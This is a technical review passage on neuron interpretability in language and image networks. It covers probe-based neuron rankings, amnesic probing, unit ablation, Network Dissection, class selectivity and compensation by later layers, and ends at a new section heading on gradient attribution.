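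The greedy search can miss neurons that are informative only in combination. In the earlier example, a word is plural exactly when neurons a and b differ, and neither neuron alone carries information about number. The Gaussian probe could use the pair, since a and b are positively correlated in singular words and negatively correlated in plural ones. But selecting either neuron first would not improve the probe.

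The probe's Gaussian assumption also causes it to miss informative dimensions. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues show two fastText dimensions that are informative about number in Portuguese but don't look Gaussian together. Their probe missed this pair, which they found only by fitting a different distribution. Poor fit also made the estimated information fall after the search had added a certain number of neurons, although extra neurons can't remove information. They therefore report the best estimate for any subset of the selected neurons.

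*A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022), a later attempt at the same task, has a problem similar to the one Antverg and Belinkov describe. It compares probes by how much mutual information they can extract, and concedes that this differs from the real aim of finding the parts of a network that encode a property.

### A ranking without a probe

Antverg and Belinkov introduced Probeless, which requires no training. For each value z of a property, they compute q(z), the average representation of the words with that value. A neuron's score is the sum of the absolute differences between its averages:

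r = Σ |q(z) − q(z′)|, summed over all pairs of values z and z′

The table gives an example with three tenses.

| Neuron | Average, past | Average, present | Average, future | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 + 5 + 5 = 10 |

The ranking is C, A, B. Neuron C comes first even though its averages don't separate past from present, because one large difference can outweigh several smaller ones. The printed formula counts each pair in both orders, which doubles every score but doesn't change the ranking.

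The Probeless score doesn't depend on how much a neuron's activations vary within each value. If neuron A's activations typically lie within 0.1 of the average for their tense, it separates the tenses almost perfectly. If they typically lie 20 away, it is nearly useless to a probe, but its score is still 4. The ranking therefore favors neurons with a wide range of activations.

### Two probes and seven rankings

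Antverg and Belinkov tested the rankings on nine languages: Arabic, Bulgarian, English, Finnish, French, Hindi, Russian, Spanish and Turkish. They used 13 morphological attributes (grammatical properties such as tense, gender and case). Not every language has every attribute, which left 52 combinations of language and attribute. They examined each combination in the output vectors of layers 2, 7 and 12 of multilingual BERT, giving 156 configurations with 768 neurons each. They repeated the experiments on XLM-R, another multilingual transformer.

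In each configuration, they used three rankings, both in order and in reverse, plus a random order, for seven in total. They gave the top neurons from each, from a few up to 150, to a linear probe and a Gaussian probe. A reversed ranking puts the supposedly least informative neurons first, so any probe should do badly with it.

The results fell into three patterns.

| Pattern | Result |
|---|---|
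| Standard, in almost half of the configurations | All three rankings beat the random order, which beat all the reversed rankings |
| Gaussian probe ahead | Beyond a certain number of neurons, the Gaussian probe did better with a random or reversed ranking than the linear probe did with its own ranking |
| Linear probe ahead | The linear probe did better with a random or reversed ranking than the Gaussian probe did with its own ranking |

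In the last two patterns, the usual evaluation, which tests each ranking with its own probe, would be misleading. A researcher who saw the Gaussian probe score higher would conclude that the Gaussian method had found better neurons, but that probe would have scored higher even with the neurons its method ranked lowest. The rankings were still informative. Over all configurations, each probe did significantly better with a ranking in its proper order than with a random one, and better with a random one than with a reversed one.

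### Does the Gaussian probe memorise?

With 10 neurons, the Gaussian probe was significantly more accurate than the linear probe on six of the seven rankings. With 50 or 150 neurons, it was more accurate on five. But beyond a certain number of neurons, its probe selectivity was lower than the linear probe's in every configuration and for every ranking. Antverg and Belinkov infer that the Gaussian probe tends to memorise the label of each word type. They add that the Gaussian probe is ahead in most of the part-of-speech configurations. Many words in that task belong to closed classes, such as pronouns and determiners, which are easy to memorise.

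The size of the probe makes this plausible. For each value of an attribute, a Gaussian probe estimates a mean and a variance for every neuron and a covariance for every pair. That comes to 65 parameters for 10 neurons and 11,475 for 150. A linear probe needs only about one weight per neuron. But the boundaries between values can also be curved in a Gaussian probe, so some of its lead may come from information that is inaccessible to a linear probe.

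Where the linear probe did better, the Gaussian probe's accuracy stayed mediocre and sometimes dropped as it received more neurons, even below the accuracy of always guessing the most common value. According to Antverg and Belinkov, this happens because, for some attributes, few or no informative neurons have activations that follow a bell curve.

Comparing the rankings fairly requires holding the probe fixed. With few neurons, even the linear probe did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own, but with more neurons its own ranking was better. The Gaussian ranking's greedy selection could explain this, since it checks every possible choice for the first neuron but a shrinking share of the possible groups after that. The Probeless ranking usually did worse than the other two.

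Some rankings were also more stable across languages than others. In layer 7, the 100 neurons Probeless selected for number in Spanish and the 100 it selected in French had 70 in common, while two random selections of 100 from 768 would share about 13 on average. The Gaussian ranking was rarely as consistent, which may be a weakness in a model that processes both languages with the same weights. The three methods' selections overlapped more than chance would predict, usually most between Linear and Probeless.

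### Changing the selected neurons

These comparisons all concern the information that neurons encode. To find out which rankings pick neurons that the model uses, Antverg and Belinkov changed the top-ranked neurons in a word's representation, ran the remaining layers and checked which word the model predicted. They did this for number and tense in English, and for number, tense and gender in Spanish and French.

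They measured the error rate, which is how often the model predicts a word other than the original. They also measured "correct lemma, wrong value" (CLWV), which counts only predictions that keep the word's base form, or lemma, and change the attribute in question. When they intervened on tense, changing "makes" to "made" counted towards CLWV. Changing it to "make" did not, because the tense is still present, and neither did changing it to "prepared", which is a different verb. A high CLWV with few other errors would mean that the selected neurons control the attribute and little else.

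They first set the selected neurons to zero. In most configurations, this had no effect on the output until they had zeroed about 400 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12. When errors did appear, the model mostly predicted common words such as "and" or "if", and with 600 to 700 neurons zeroed it often predicted meaningless punctuation. CLWV stayed very low, which is perhaps unsurprising, since zeroing a neuron that encodes tense doesn't specify which other tense to use. No ranking was clearly better than another, and in some configurations a reversed ranking worked better than the proper one.

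They then moved each selected neuron towards the value they wanted. To turn a word with value z into one with value z′, they replaced its activations h with

h + α · (q(z′) − q(z))

where the factor α is 8 for the top-ranked neuron and decreases to 0 for the lowest-ranked one. With 50 neurons from the Probeless ranking for Spanish gender in layer 2, this produced an error rate of 49% and a CLWV of 37%. Zeroing the same neurons gave 1% and 0%.

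As they shifted more neurons, CLWV rose and then levelled off, and further changes mainly caused other errors. They recorded CLWV where it levelled off. Eight pairs of language and attribute, each tested in three layers, give 24 comparisons for each type of model. The table shows how often each ranking had the highest CLWV, counted from their published figures.

| Model | Probeless | Linear | Gaussian | Tie |
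|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 19 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| XLM-R | 11 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| Separate models for each language | 13 | 7 | 2 | 2 |

Probeless usually needed fewer neurons as well. For Spanish number in layer 12 of multilingual BERT, it reached a CLWV of 40% with 80 neurons, while Linear reached 23% with 150 and Gaussian 16% with 140. For English tense, however, Linear had the highest CLWV in every layer of every model. Probeless also caused more errors of other kinds, so its neurons evidently affect more than the chosen attribute.

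Antverg and Belinkov conclude that Probeless tends to rank highly the neurons that the model uses, although it does worse in probing. They also conclude that the information a model encodes overlaps with the information it uses but is not the same.

### Two other explanations for the lead of Probeless

The shift favors Probeless because it moves each neuron in proportion to the difference between two class averages, and Probeless ranks neurons by that same difference. For an attribute with two values, no other set of the same number of neurons could produce a larger total shift. The reversed Probeless ranking selects neurons whose averages hardly differ, so the shift barely changes them. Some of Probeless's lead may therefore reflect a larger intervention instead of a better choice of neurons. Linear may benefit too, because its top neurons overlap most with those of Probeless. A fairer comparison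 would give every ranking a shift of the same total size.

Redundancy could also make one ranking better for probing and another better for interventions. Suppose a layer has ten nearly identical neurons for plural number. After the Gaussian search has chosen one, the other nine add almost nothing to the probe's performance, so the search selects different neurons. Probeless scores each neuron separately and ranks all ten near the top. Nine of them add little to a probe that already uses the tenth, but someone who wants to change the model's output may have to alter all ten, since any left unchanged would still encode the original number. Probeless could therefore do worse in probing and better in interventions even if the model used every neuron that each method selected.

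The shifts can push a neuron's activation far outside its normal range. If the top-ranked neuron averages 1 for present tense and 3 for past tense, moving a word from present to past adds 16 to its activation, bringing it to around 17. Antverg and Belinkov tried maximum factors between 1 and 12 and found that low ones produced low CLWV. Such shifts show that the neurons can influence the output, but not necessarily that they do so at normal activations.

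The experiment is therefore good evidence that probing accuracy is a poor guide to which neurons can change the output. It is weaker evidence that the probes found information the model does not use.

### Removing a concept's directions

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested more directly whether BERT uses a property. They removed the property from BERT's representations, which should make its word predictions worse if it relies on that property. They removed directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons, instead of individual neurons, so their method can remove information that no single neuron carries.

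The procedure trains a linear probe to predict the property, removes the directions the probe relies on, and trains a new probe on what remains. It repeats this until a probe does at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label. Suppose a probe relies on the direction (0.6, 0.8) and two neurons have activations of 2 and 1. The component along that direction is 0.6 · 2 + 0.8 · 1 = 2. Subtracting 2 · (0.6, 0.8) leaves activations of 0.8 and −0.6. Both activations are still nonzero, but their weighted sum is 0, so the probe can no longer use them to predict the property.

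Removing many directions damages a representation whatever they encode, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. They attribute damage to the property only if it exceeds the damage from random removal. The table gives their results for the last layer of BERT base. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly because the words were visible in the input.

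| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Word accuracy, property removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 738 | 76.00% (11.44%) | 7.05% | 12.31% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 585 | 89.50% (13.22%) | 12.31% | 56.47% |
| Coarse parts of speech | 264 | 92.34% (31.76%) | 61.92% | 89.65% |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.53% (86.09%) | 83.14% | 92.56% |
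| Starts of phrases | 36 | 85.12% (59.25%) | 94.21% | 93.75% |
| Ends of phrases | 22 | 83.09% (58.51%) | 94.32% | 93.86% |

The clearest evidence of use is for parts of speech. Removing the coarse tags cost 32 points, while removing random directions cost fewer than 5. When Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct tags back and trained its output layer to use them, accuracy recovered fully, which suggests that the removal had not destroyed much else. (They call this a control for selectivity, which adds yet another meaning to that word.)

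The 87-point loss for dependency labels is much weaker evidence than it seems, because random removal caused a loss of almost 82 points. The procedure removed 738 of 768 dimensions, so little of the representation was left in either case. Restoring the labels raised accuracy to only 74%.

Phrase boundaries show the opposite combination. A probe could find them far better than guessing would, but removing them slightly improved word prediction. The model therefore encodes phrase boundaries but does not use them, at least after the last layer. BERT may have used them earlier, since prediction got somewhat worse when Elazar and colleagues removed them from the middle layers and hid the words from the input.

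They also report almost no correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removal, but six properties are too few to show that the two are unrelated in general.

### Hidden and visible words

BERT is trained to predict masked words. With the words masked, its accuracy was 57% before any removal. Removing information about coarse parts of speech lowered accuracy to 33%, while removing random directions lowered it to 55%. Removing information about dependency labels lowered accuracy exactly as much as removing random directions, so by the researchers' own criterion there is no evidence that BERT uses that information.

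Removing part-of-speech information reduced accuracy very unevenly. Accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners, such as "the", and from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. Without this information, the model often replaced function words with content words, for example "and" with "rotate". A result for a whole property can therefore hide large differences between its values.

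Hiding the words also changed which layers mattered. With visible words, a probe could predict coarse parts of speech from every layer with over 80% accuracy, but removing part-of-speech information did the most damage in layer 11. With hidden words, removal had the largest effects around layer 3 and in layer 12, although probes could predict the tags accurately only towards the end of the network. Antverg and Belinkov never hid the words, so their interventions tested which neurons the model uses to reproduce a visible word. Different neurons may matter for predicting a hidden word.

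The removal is also incomplete, because it affects only information that a linear probe can read. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers and left the words visible, later layers evidently rebuilt much of it, since probes on those layers came within about 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. So if removing a property from an early layer does little damage, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't need the property.

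### A test on newer models

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* applies the distinction between encoded and used information to two small open models, Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (1 billion). The experiment ablates features instead of neurons. These features are the units of a transcoder, a separately trained network that imitates the model's feed-forward blocks with only a few units active at a time.

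For each prompt, the researchers traced which features contributed to a probe's score for a concept and, separately, which contributed to the model's choice of next token (a word or part of a word). They grouped the features by whether they appeared in only the first trace, only the second, or both. They then ablated each group and measured the probe score and how often the model's top token changed. The table gives the results for Gemma.

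| Concept (original probe score) | Probe-only features ablated | Token-only features ablated | Shared features ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (102.52) | 41.28, token changed in 0% | 101.82, 100% | 36.50, 38% |
| Sentiment (28.31) | −12.11, 0% | 28.70, 100% | 0.57, 30% |
| Reasoning (−21.44) | −16.39, 0% | −20.91, 92% | −11.24, 17% |
| Truthfulness (41.87) | 29.84, 25% | 41.84, 100% | 2.93, 67% |

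Ablating about 190 probe-only features for toxicity removed more than half of the probe score without changing a single predicted token. In Llama, ablating probe-only features also left the predicted tokens unchanged, while ablating token-only features changed them in every case. Llama's truthfulness result means little, however, because the probe was only 55% accurate and the trace had about 11 probe-only features.

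The probe in this experiment is the difference between the average representations of two classes. For a two-valued concept, a neuron's Probeless score is the absolute value of its entry in that difference. Readouts based on class averages can therefore also depend on features that have no visible effect on the next token.

The claim that concept and output circuits do not overlap is too strong, though. The shared features made up a substantial part of both traces, and for toxicity, reasoning and truthfulness, ablating them changed the probe score more than ablating the probe-only features did. The other two groups are also separate partly by definition, because the researchers excluded from the probe-only group every feature that their method had traced to the next token. They did not ablate random features, which would have shown how easily the token changes when the model is disturbed.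 A feature that does not change the next token may still affect a later one, for example when the model has read an insult and begins its reply with a neutral word.

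## Ablation of selective units in language and image networks

Antverg and Belinkov often had to zero hundreds of neurons in multilingual BERT before its predictions changed. In an older recurrent language model, zeroing a single neuron lowered accuracy on one kind of sentence from 92% to 48%. This difference is partly due to the networks, but the result of an ablation also depends on how researchers design it and what they measure.

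### Designing an ablation

The first choice is what value to fix the neuron at. In the earlier example with two neurons, both are normally at zero for singular nouns, so fixing them at their average added a false plural signal. A similar effect may explain why Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average did more damage than fixing them at zero, in networks whose units turn all negative values into zero.

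Researchers usually regard zeroing a transformer component's output as more disruptive than fixing it at its average. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains why. Each component adds its output to a shared vector that later components read. If a component's output is always close to 50, later components may depend on roughly that value, even if its small variations have nothing to do with the task. Zeroing the output can therefore disrupt relevant parts of the network, whereas fixing it at its average preserves the value they depend on.

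Resampling replaces a neuron's activation with the one it has on a different input. This value really occurs, but the result depends on the input chosen, so researchers have to average over several inputs. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares these methods with a constant chosen by optimisation. It also computes a separate average for each position in the text, since a component may behave differently at the start of a sentence.

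The other choices are how many neurons to ablate, which behaviour to measure and what to compare the result with. The usual comparison is with the same number of random neurons, much as Elazar and colleagues compared a property's directions with random ones. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) reports that, in one recent language model, ablating the 28 neurons whose impact differed most between examples of the task and random text lowered performance by 17.8%. Ablating 28 random neurons, or neurons with a high average impact on all inputs, made almost no difference.

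### Two units for singular and plural

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) ablated every unit of an LSTM language model, one at a time. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network whose units have gates that control what they store. The model had two layers of 650 units and had learned to predict the next word in Wikipedia text.

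Lakretz and colleagues tested the model on subject-verb agreement. After "the boys near the car", it should give "greet" a higher probability than "greets". Accuracy is the share of sentences in which it does, so guessing would give 50%. They generated 600 sentences for each combination of sentence structure and grammatical number, using a small set of nouns, verbs and adverbs. They then set one unit at a time to zero and repeated the test.

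Two units, 776 and 988, stood out. The table shows the effect on accuracy of ablating each one, with a dash where accuracy fell by less than 10 points.

| Example | Intact model | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy greets | 100% | – | – |
| the boys greet | 100% | – | – |
| the boy openly and deliberately greets | 98.7% | – | 82% |
| the boys openly and deliberately greet | 99.3% | 79.2% | – |
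| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
| the boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
| the boys near the cars greet | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |
| the boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2% | – | 54.0% |
| the boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2% | 63.7% | – |
| the boys near Pat greet | 68.9% | 39.9% | – |

Ablating unit 776 reduced accuracy only on sentences with plural subjects, and ablating unit 988 reduced it only on those with singular subjects. Ablating any other unit did not consistently reduce accuracy to around chance when a noun of the opposite number came between the subject and the verb.

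To find out what the two units do, Lakretz and colleagues recorded their gates word by word. An LSTM unit updates its stored value C as follows:

Cₜ = fₜ · Cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · C̃ₜ

Here C̃ₜ is a candidate value computed from the current word and the network's previous state. The forget gate fₜ determines how much of the old value the unit keeps, and the input gate iₜ how much of the candidate it adds. Both gates lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that at "boy" the forget gate is 0, the input gate is 1 and the candidate is −0.9, so the unit stores −0.9. If the forget gate is 1 and the input gate is 0 during "near the cars", the value is still −0.9 when the model chooses a verb.

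Units 776 and 988 behave almost exactly like this. Unit 988 stores a negative value after a singular subject and barely opens its input gate for a plural one, while unit 776 does the reverse. The weights from both units to the output layer clearly separate singular from plural verb forms. The gating also suggests why each ablation affected only one grammatical number. Unit 988 stores little when the subject is plural, so fixing it at zero hardly changes it. Fixing it at its average might have affected both singular and plural.

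The gates need a signal that the subject's verb is still to come. To find units that could provide it, Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict each word's depth in the syntactic tree and picked out the units with exceptionally large weights. Because weights can be misleading when units are correlated, they also ablated these "syntax units" together. On most of the sentences with an intervening noun, this did significantly more damage than ablating random groups of the same size, of which they tried 1,000.

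One of the syntax units, unit 1150, stays active from the subject to its verb, even if another verb comes in between, and then its activity drops abruptly. It has unusually strong positive weights to the forget gates of both number units and strong negative weights to their input gates. While active, it therefore pushes the number units to keep what they have stored and ignore new nouns. This part of the explanation is based on weights and recorded activity, which are weaker evidence than ablating unit 1150 alone would provide.

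### Why redundancy did not hide the number units

The model encodes number redundantly. Without the two number units, a linear probe on the remaining units could still decode the subject's number for several words. But at the next noun, the probe's predictions reversed, because these units track the number of the most recent noun. Lakretz and colleagues identified ten such short-range units. Ablating all ten lowered accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than ablating random groups of ten.

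Ablating unit 776 makes little difference in "the boys greet" because the short-range units can supply the number. In "the boys near the car greet", the short-range units supply the wrong number and can't compensate for the ablation, which is why the search succeeded. If Lakretz and colleagues had tested only simple sentences, they would have found no number units, even though the network would have contained the same units, storing the same values.

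A test on ordinary text alone could also have missed unit 988. On sentences from a natural corpus, ablating unit 776 reduced accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but ablating unit 988 had no comparable effect. The corpus mixes many kinds of sentence, and too few of them may depend on unit 988 for its removal to noticeably lower the average. Lakretz and colleagues report that their main findings also held in models trained from other random starting points and with other settings, so the findings do not seem to be specific to one network.

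### Network Dissection

In image networks, researchers often began with what a unit responds to and only then asked whether it mattered. A unit in a convolutional network has an activation at every position in an image, which together form its activation map. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compare these maps with images in which people have labelled the regions that show particular objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. The method has four steps:

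1. Record the unit's activation map for every labelled image.
2. Choose a threshold that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and mark the region above the threshold.
4. For each concept, divide the area that lies in both the marked region and the labelled region by the area that lies in either. The result is the intersection over union (IoU).

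Suppose the unit's threshold marks 50 pixels across the images, the labels mark 200 as "dog", and 30 pixels are in both sets. The union has 50 + 200 − 30 = 220 pixels, so the IoU is 30/220, or about 0.14.

Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for its best-matching concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04, a lenient threshold. In the example, an overlap of 10 pixels would give an IoU of 10/240, or 0.042, so the unit would count as a dog detector even though 80% of the pixels it marks show something else. The IoU also depends on how common the concept is. Even if all 50 marked pixels were on dogs, the IoU would be only 0.25, because dogs cover 200 pixels.

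In the highest convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, people accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by people, counting only units whose meaning human raters could agree on. In the lowest layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels.

A label can also be too narrow. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, searched for combinations of concepts joined by "and", "or" and "not". In the last convolutional layer of another classifier, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with a single label to 0.099 with combinations of up to ten concepts. Network Dissection labelled one unit "bullring", but the longer description showed that it responds to sports fields in general, except football fields.

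Bau and colleagues also replaced the 256 units of an AlexNet layer with 256 random mixtures of them. This rotation preserves all the information, so a network could classify images just as well from the mixtures, but the mixtures matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. Single units in this layer therefore match human concepts much better than arbitrary directions do, which is a good reason to study them, though it does not establish that the network depends on any particular unit.

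### Are selective units more important?

Morcos and colleagues mainly wanted to know why some networks generalise better than others. They trained networks on images with partly shuffled labels, which forced the networks to memorise, and found that these networks lost accuracy sooner as more units were set to zero. Even among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled images, the five that generalised best withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst. This suggested that networks that depend strongly on a few units tend to generalise poorly.

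They then tested whether units that respond selectively to one class are more important than other units. They ablated units one at a time in three networks and measured the loss on test images from all classes. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from ablating it was 0.095, close to zero. In a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so ablating selective units tended to do less damage. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, ablating selective units was no more harmful than ablating others.

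Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that interpreting networks through such units could be misleading. They added that they had measured selectivity only for classes, so the result might not apply to units that respond to features such as textures or object parts.

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied that overall accuracy was the wrong measure. They ablated units in networks that sort images into 365 kinds of place. One AlexNet unit responded to beds. Setting it to zero lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Ablating a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, ablating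 the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

When every class has the same number of test images, overall accuracy is the average of the class accuracies. If removing a selective unit lowers accuracy by 50 points on one of 365 classes, the average falls by only 0.14 points. Removing a less selective unit that lowers accuracy by one point on each of 100 classes reduces the average by 0.27 points, so by this measure the less selective unit looks twice as important.

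Zhou and colleagues found this reversal in their own data. Ablating more selective units tended to reduce overall accuracy less, as Morcos and colleagues had reported, but tended to reduce accuracy on the worst-affected class more. Because both comparisons used the same units and ablations, this is strong evidence that much of the disagreement came from the choice of measure.

When a unit is ablated, the largest accuracy drop among 365 classes will look large even if the unit has no special role, because random variation alone makes some classes lose accuracy. Zhou and colleagues therefore also ablated random mixtures of units, as in the rotation test of Network Dissection, and found that these reduced accuracy on their worst-affected classes less than single units did. A unit's selectivity only partly predicted which class would lose the most accuracy. A classifier that used selectivity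 to make this prediction was right 38% of the time, which is far better than guessing among 365 classes but still wrong for most units.

### Twenty units for ski resorts

Accuracy on a single class also depends on groups of units. Zhou and colleagues repeatedly removed whichever unit most reduced accuracy on a chosen class. Removing five units lowered accuracy on that class by an average of 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by over 40, while removing random units made a negligible difference. But they apparently chose the units and measured the damage on the same images, which would exaggerate the effect.

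*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) avoided this problem by ranking units on training images and measuring how much accuracy fell on new ones. The experiment used the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, another place classifier. For each class, the researchers ranked the units by how much accuracy fell when they removed each one alone. Accuracy here means how well the network separated that class from all others, where guessing gives 50%.

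| Units set to zero | Accuracy on ski resorts (chance 50%) | Accuracy over all classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important for ski resorts | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing only the top four units reduced accuracy on ski resorts to 64.0%. According to Network Dissection, these four detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. On average across the 365 classes, removing a class's 20 most important units reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 points.

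The accuracy on ski resorts averages the share of ski resorts that the network recognises and the share of other scenes that it correctly rejects. If the network almost never mistakes another scene for a ski resort, 81.4% means that it recognised about 63% of ski resorts, and 53.5% means about 7%. That fall alone would lower accuracy over all classes by roughly 0.15 points. The actual fall was 0.7 points, so most of it probably came from small drops in accuracy on other classes that also contain snow or trees.

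Bau and colleagues chose these units by how much damage removing them caused, rather than by their selectivity, so the experiment shows that a class can depend on a few units but not that selective units are the important ones. They did find that the most interpretable units tended to matter to many classes, while units that mattered to one class or none were harder to interpret.

A unit that detects a concept shared by many classes can score low on the selectivity measure of Morcos and colleagues. Suppose a tree detector perfectly detects trees, and its activation averages 3 on half of 100 classes and 0 on the rest. Its average over the 99 classes other than the top one is about 1.5, so its class selectivity is (3 − 1.5)/(3 + 1.5), or about a third. A finding about class-selective units is therefore only indirect evidence about units that represent concepts.

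### Training networks to be less selective

In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that ablation cannot settle whether selectivity is useful, because it removes a unit from a network that has already learned to work with that unit. They instead changed selectivity during training by adding a term −α · S to the usual loss, where S is the average class selectivity of the units. Training favours low selectivity when α is negative and high selectivity when it is positive.

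In ResNet18, a convolutional network trained on Tiny ImageNet, an α of −1 reduced average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. At −3, selectivity was 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the added term. More negative values lowered accuracy. A smaller network trained on CIFAR-10 lost only about 2 points of accuracy when its average selectivity was about 20 times lower than normal. Promoting selectivity was much more harmful, and with an α of 5, ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25%.

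A network trained to have less selective single units might move that selectivity into weighted combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos looked for the most selective combinations and found that their selectivity fell too, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. This may be because the output has to distinguish the classes, which is also why they left the output layer out of the experiment.

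These results show that networks can classify images well with much less class selectivity than they normally learn. They are consistent with Zhou and colleagues' finding that ordinary networks depend on particular units for particular classes. A network that has learned to recognise youth hostels partly through a bed unit still depends on that unit, even if different training could have produced a network without one.

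### Later tests

The effect of ablation also depends on the units' layer and the stage of training. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet-50, a deeper network, on ImageNet and ablated increasingly large groups of units at different stages of training. In the early and middle layers, removing the most selective units always did less damage than removing random ones, though the gap was smaller early in training. In the last group of layers, removing selective units did more damage throughout training. This difference between layers may partly explain the contrast between the earlier studies, since the most striking results for single classes came from the last convolutional layers.

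Ranadive and colleagues also applied the training term of Leavitt and Morcos at different points in training. Suppressing selectivity from the start significantly lowered final accuracy, while suppressing it after the fifth pass through the data had little effect. They suggest that selective units in the earlier layers are remnants of simple solutions the network uses at the start of training. However, like Morcos and colleagues, they measured only overall accuracy, so they could have missed units that matter to a few classes.

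Recent work on other kinds of data also finds that the effects are concentrated in particular classes. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports ablating 26 units in an audio model, all of which respond to both classical music and jazz. This had a more targeted effect on classification than ablating random units, and it improved accuracy on country and pop. The paper's explanation is that the model had relied too heavily on these units. Such gains and losses would partly cancel out in an average over all genres.

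Selective units can also be irrelevant to a specific task. In a vision model that reconstructs images, *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) identifies units that closely track speckle, a grainy kind of noise. Restoring 36 of these units did not by itself improve the reconstruction.

### When later layers compensate

A unit can be important to a network even if ablating it changes no behaviour, because later layers may compensate for the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in a language model with 7 billion parameters in *The Hydra Effect*. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport a player is known for, and used resampling to ablate the attention or feed-forward output of one layer at a time.

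McGrath and colleagues compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the score of the predicted word, with all later layers held at their original values. The total effect is how much the score changes when the layer is ablated and later layers can change in response. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because ablating a layer can also disrupt later ones.

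When McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer, two changes in later layers partly made up for the loss. A later attention layer often contributed more to the predicted word's score, and late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower that score, lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score, so ablating a layer that directly contributes 10 points would lower the score by only about 3.

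Compensation of this kind is harder to detect than ordinary redundancy. In the earlier example with 4·min(1, h1 + h2), both neurons are active before the ablation, so a probe can find the second copy. A component that compensates, however, may contribute little until another one fails. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with an output x + b, where the backup b is zero while x has its normal value and replaces x otherwise. The intact network's activations would not reveal the backup. The effect does not require dropout, since this model was trained without it.

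In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found that models from several families compensated for the ablation of single attention heads on ordinary training text. The compensation varied a great deal between prompts and sometimes exceeded the effect lost. Part of it came from the normalisation step before the output, which divides the final vector by roughly its length, so removing one component automatically strengthens the others. For example, if two components contribute 3 and 4 in perpendicular directions, the vector's length is 5, and the second component counts for 4/5, or 0.8, after normalisation. If the first is ablated, the length falls to 4 and the second counts for 1.

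A null result from ablation is weak evidence mainly because later layers can compensate for what was removed. McGrath and colleagues name the experiments of Morcos and colleagues as a case where this matters, and suggest that more important components are more likely to withstand ablation. But McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers of a language model, and Rushing and Nanda ablated attention heads, so neither result shows how often later layers compensate for one neuron in an image classifier. Compensation casts doubt on any claim that a unit is unimportant, but it biases a comparison of selective and unselective units only if later layers compensate more for one kind than the other. Leavitt and Morcos mention an earlier study by Amjad and colleagues in which selective units seemed unimportant when ablated singly but beneficial when ablated cumulatively, which would fit such a bias.

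The number units that Lakretz and colleagues found were in the last layer before the output, so no later layer could compensate for their loss. Other units could still have compensated at the next word, but on the difficult sentences the short-range units encoded the wrong number.

Measuring direct effects avoids the problem of compensation but misses contributions that pass through later layers. In the model McGrath and colleagues studied, ablating the early layers did a great deal of damage, even though those layers had almost no direct effect on the predicted word.

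## Gradient attribution and the search for fact neurons

BERT base has 36,864 neurons in the hidden layers of its feed-forward blocks alone, so researchers often use gradients instead of ablation to find the few neurons worth altering. The best-known gradient-based search looked for neurons that store single facts, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. It found neurons that influence BERT's answers, but researchers still disagree about whether those neurons store the facts.

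### From one slope to many

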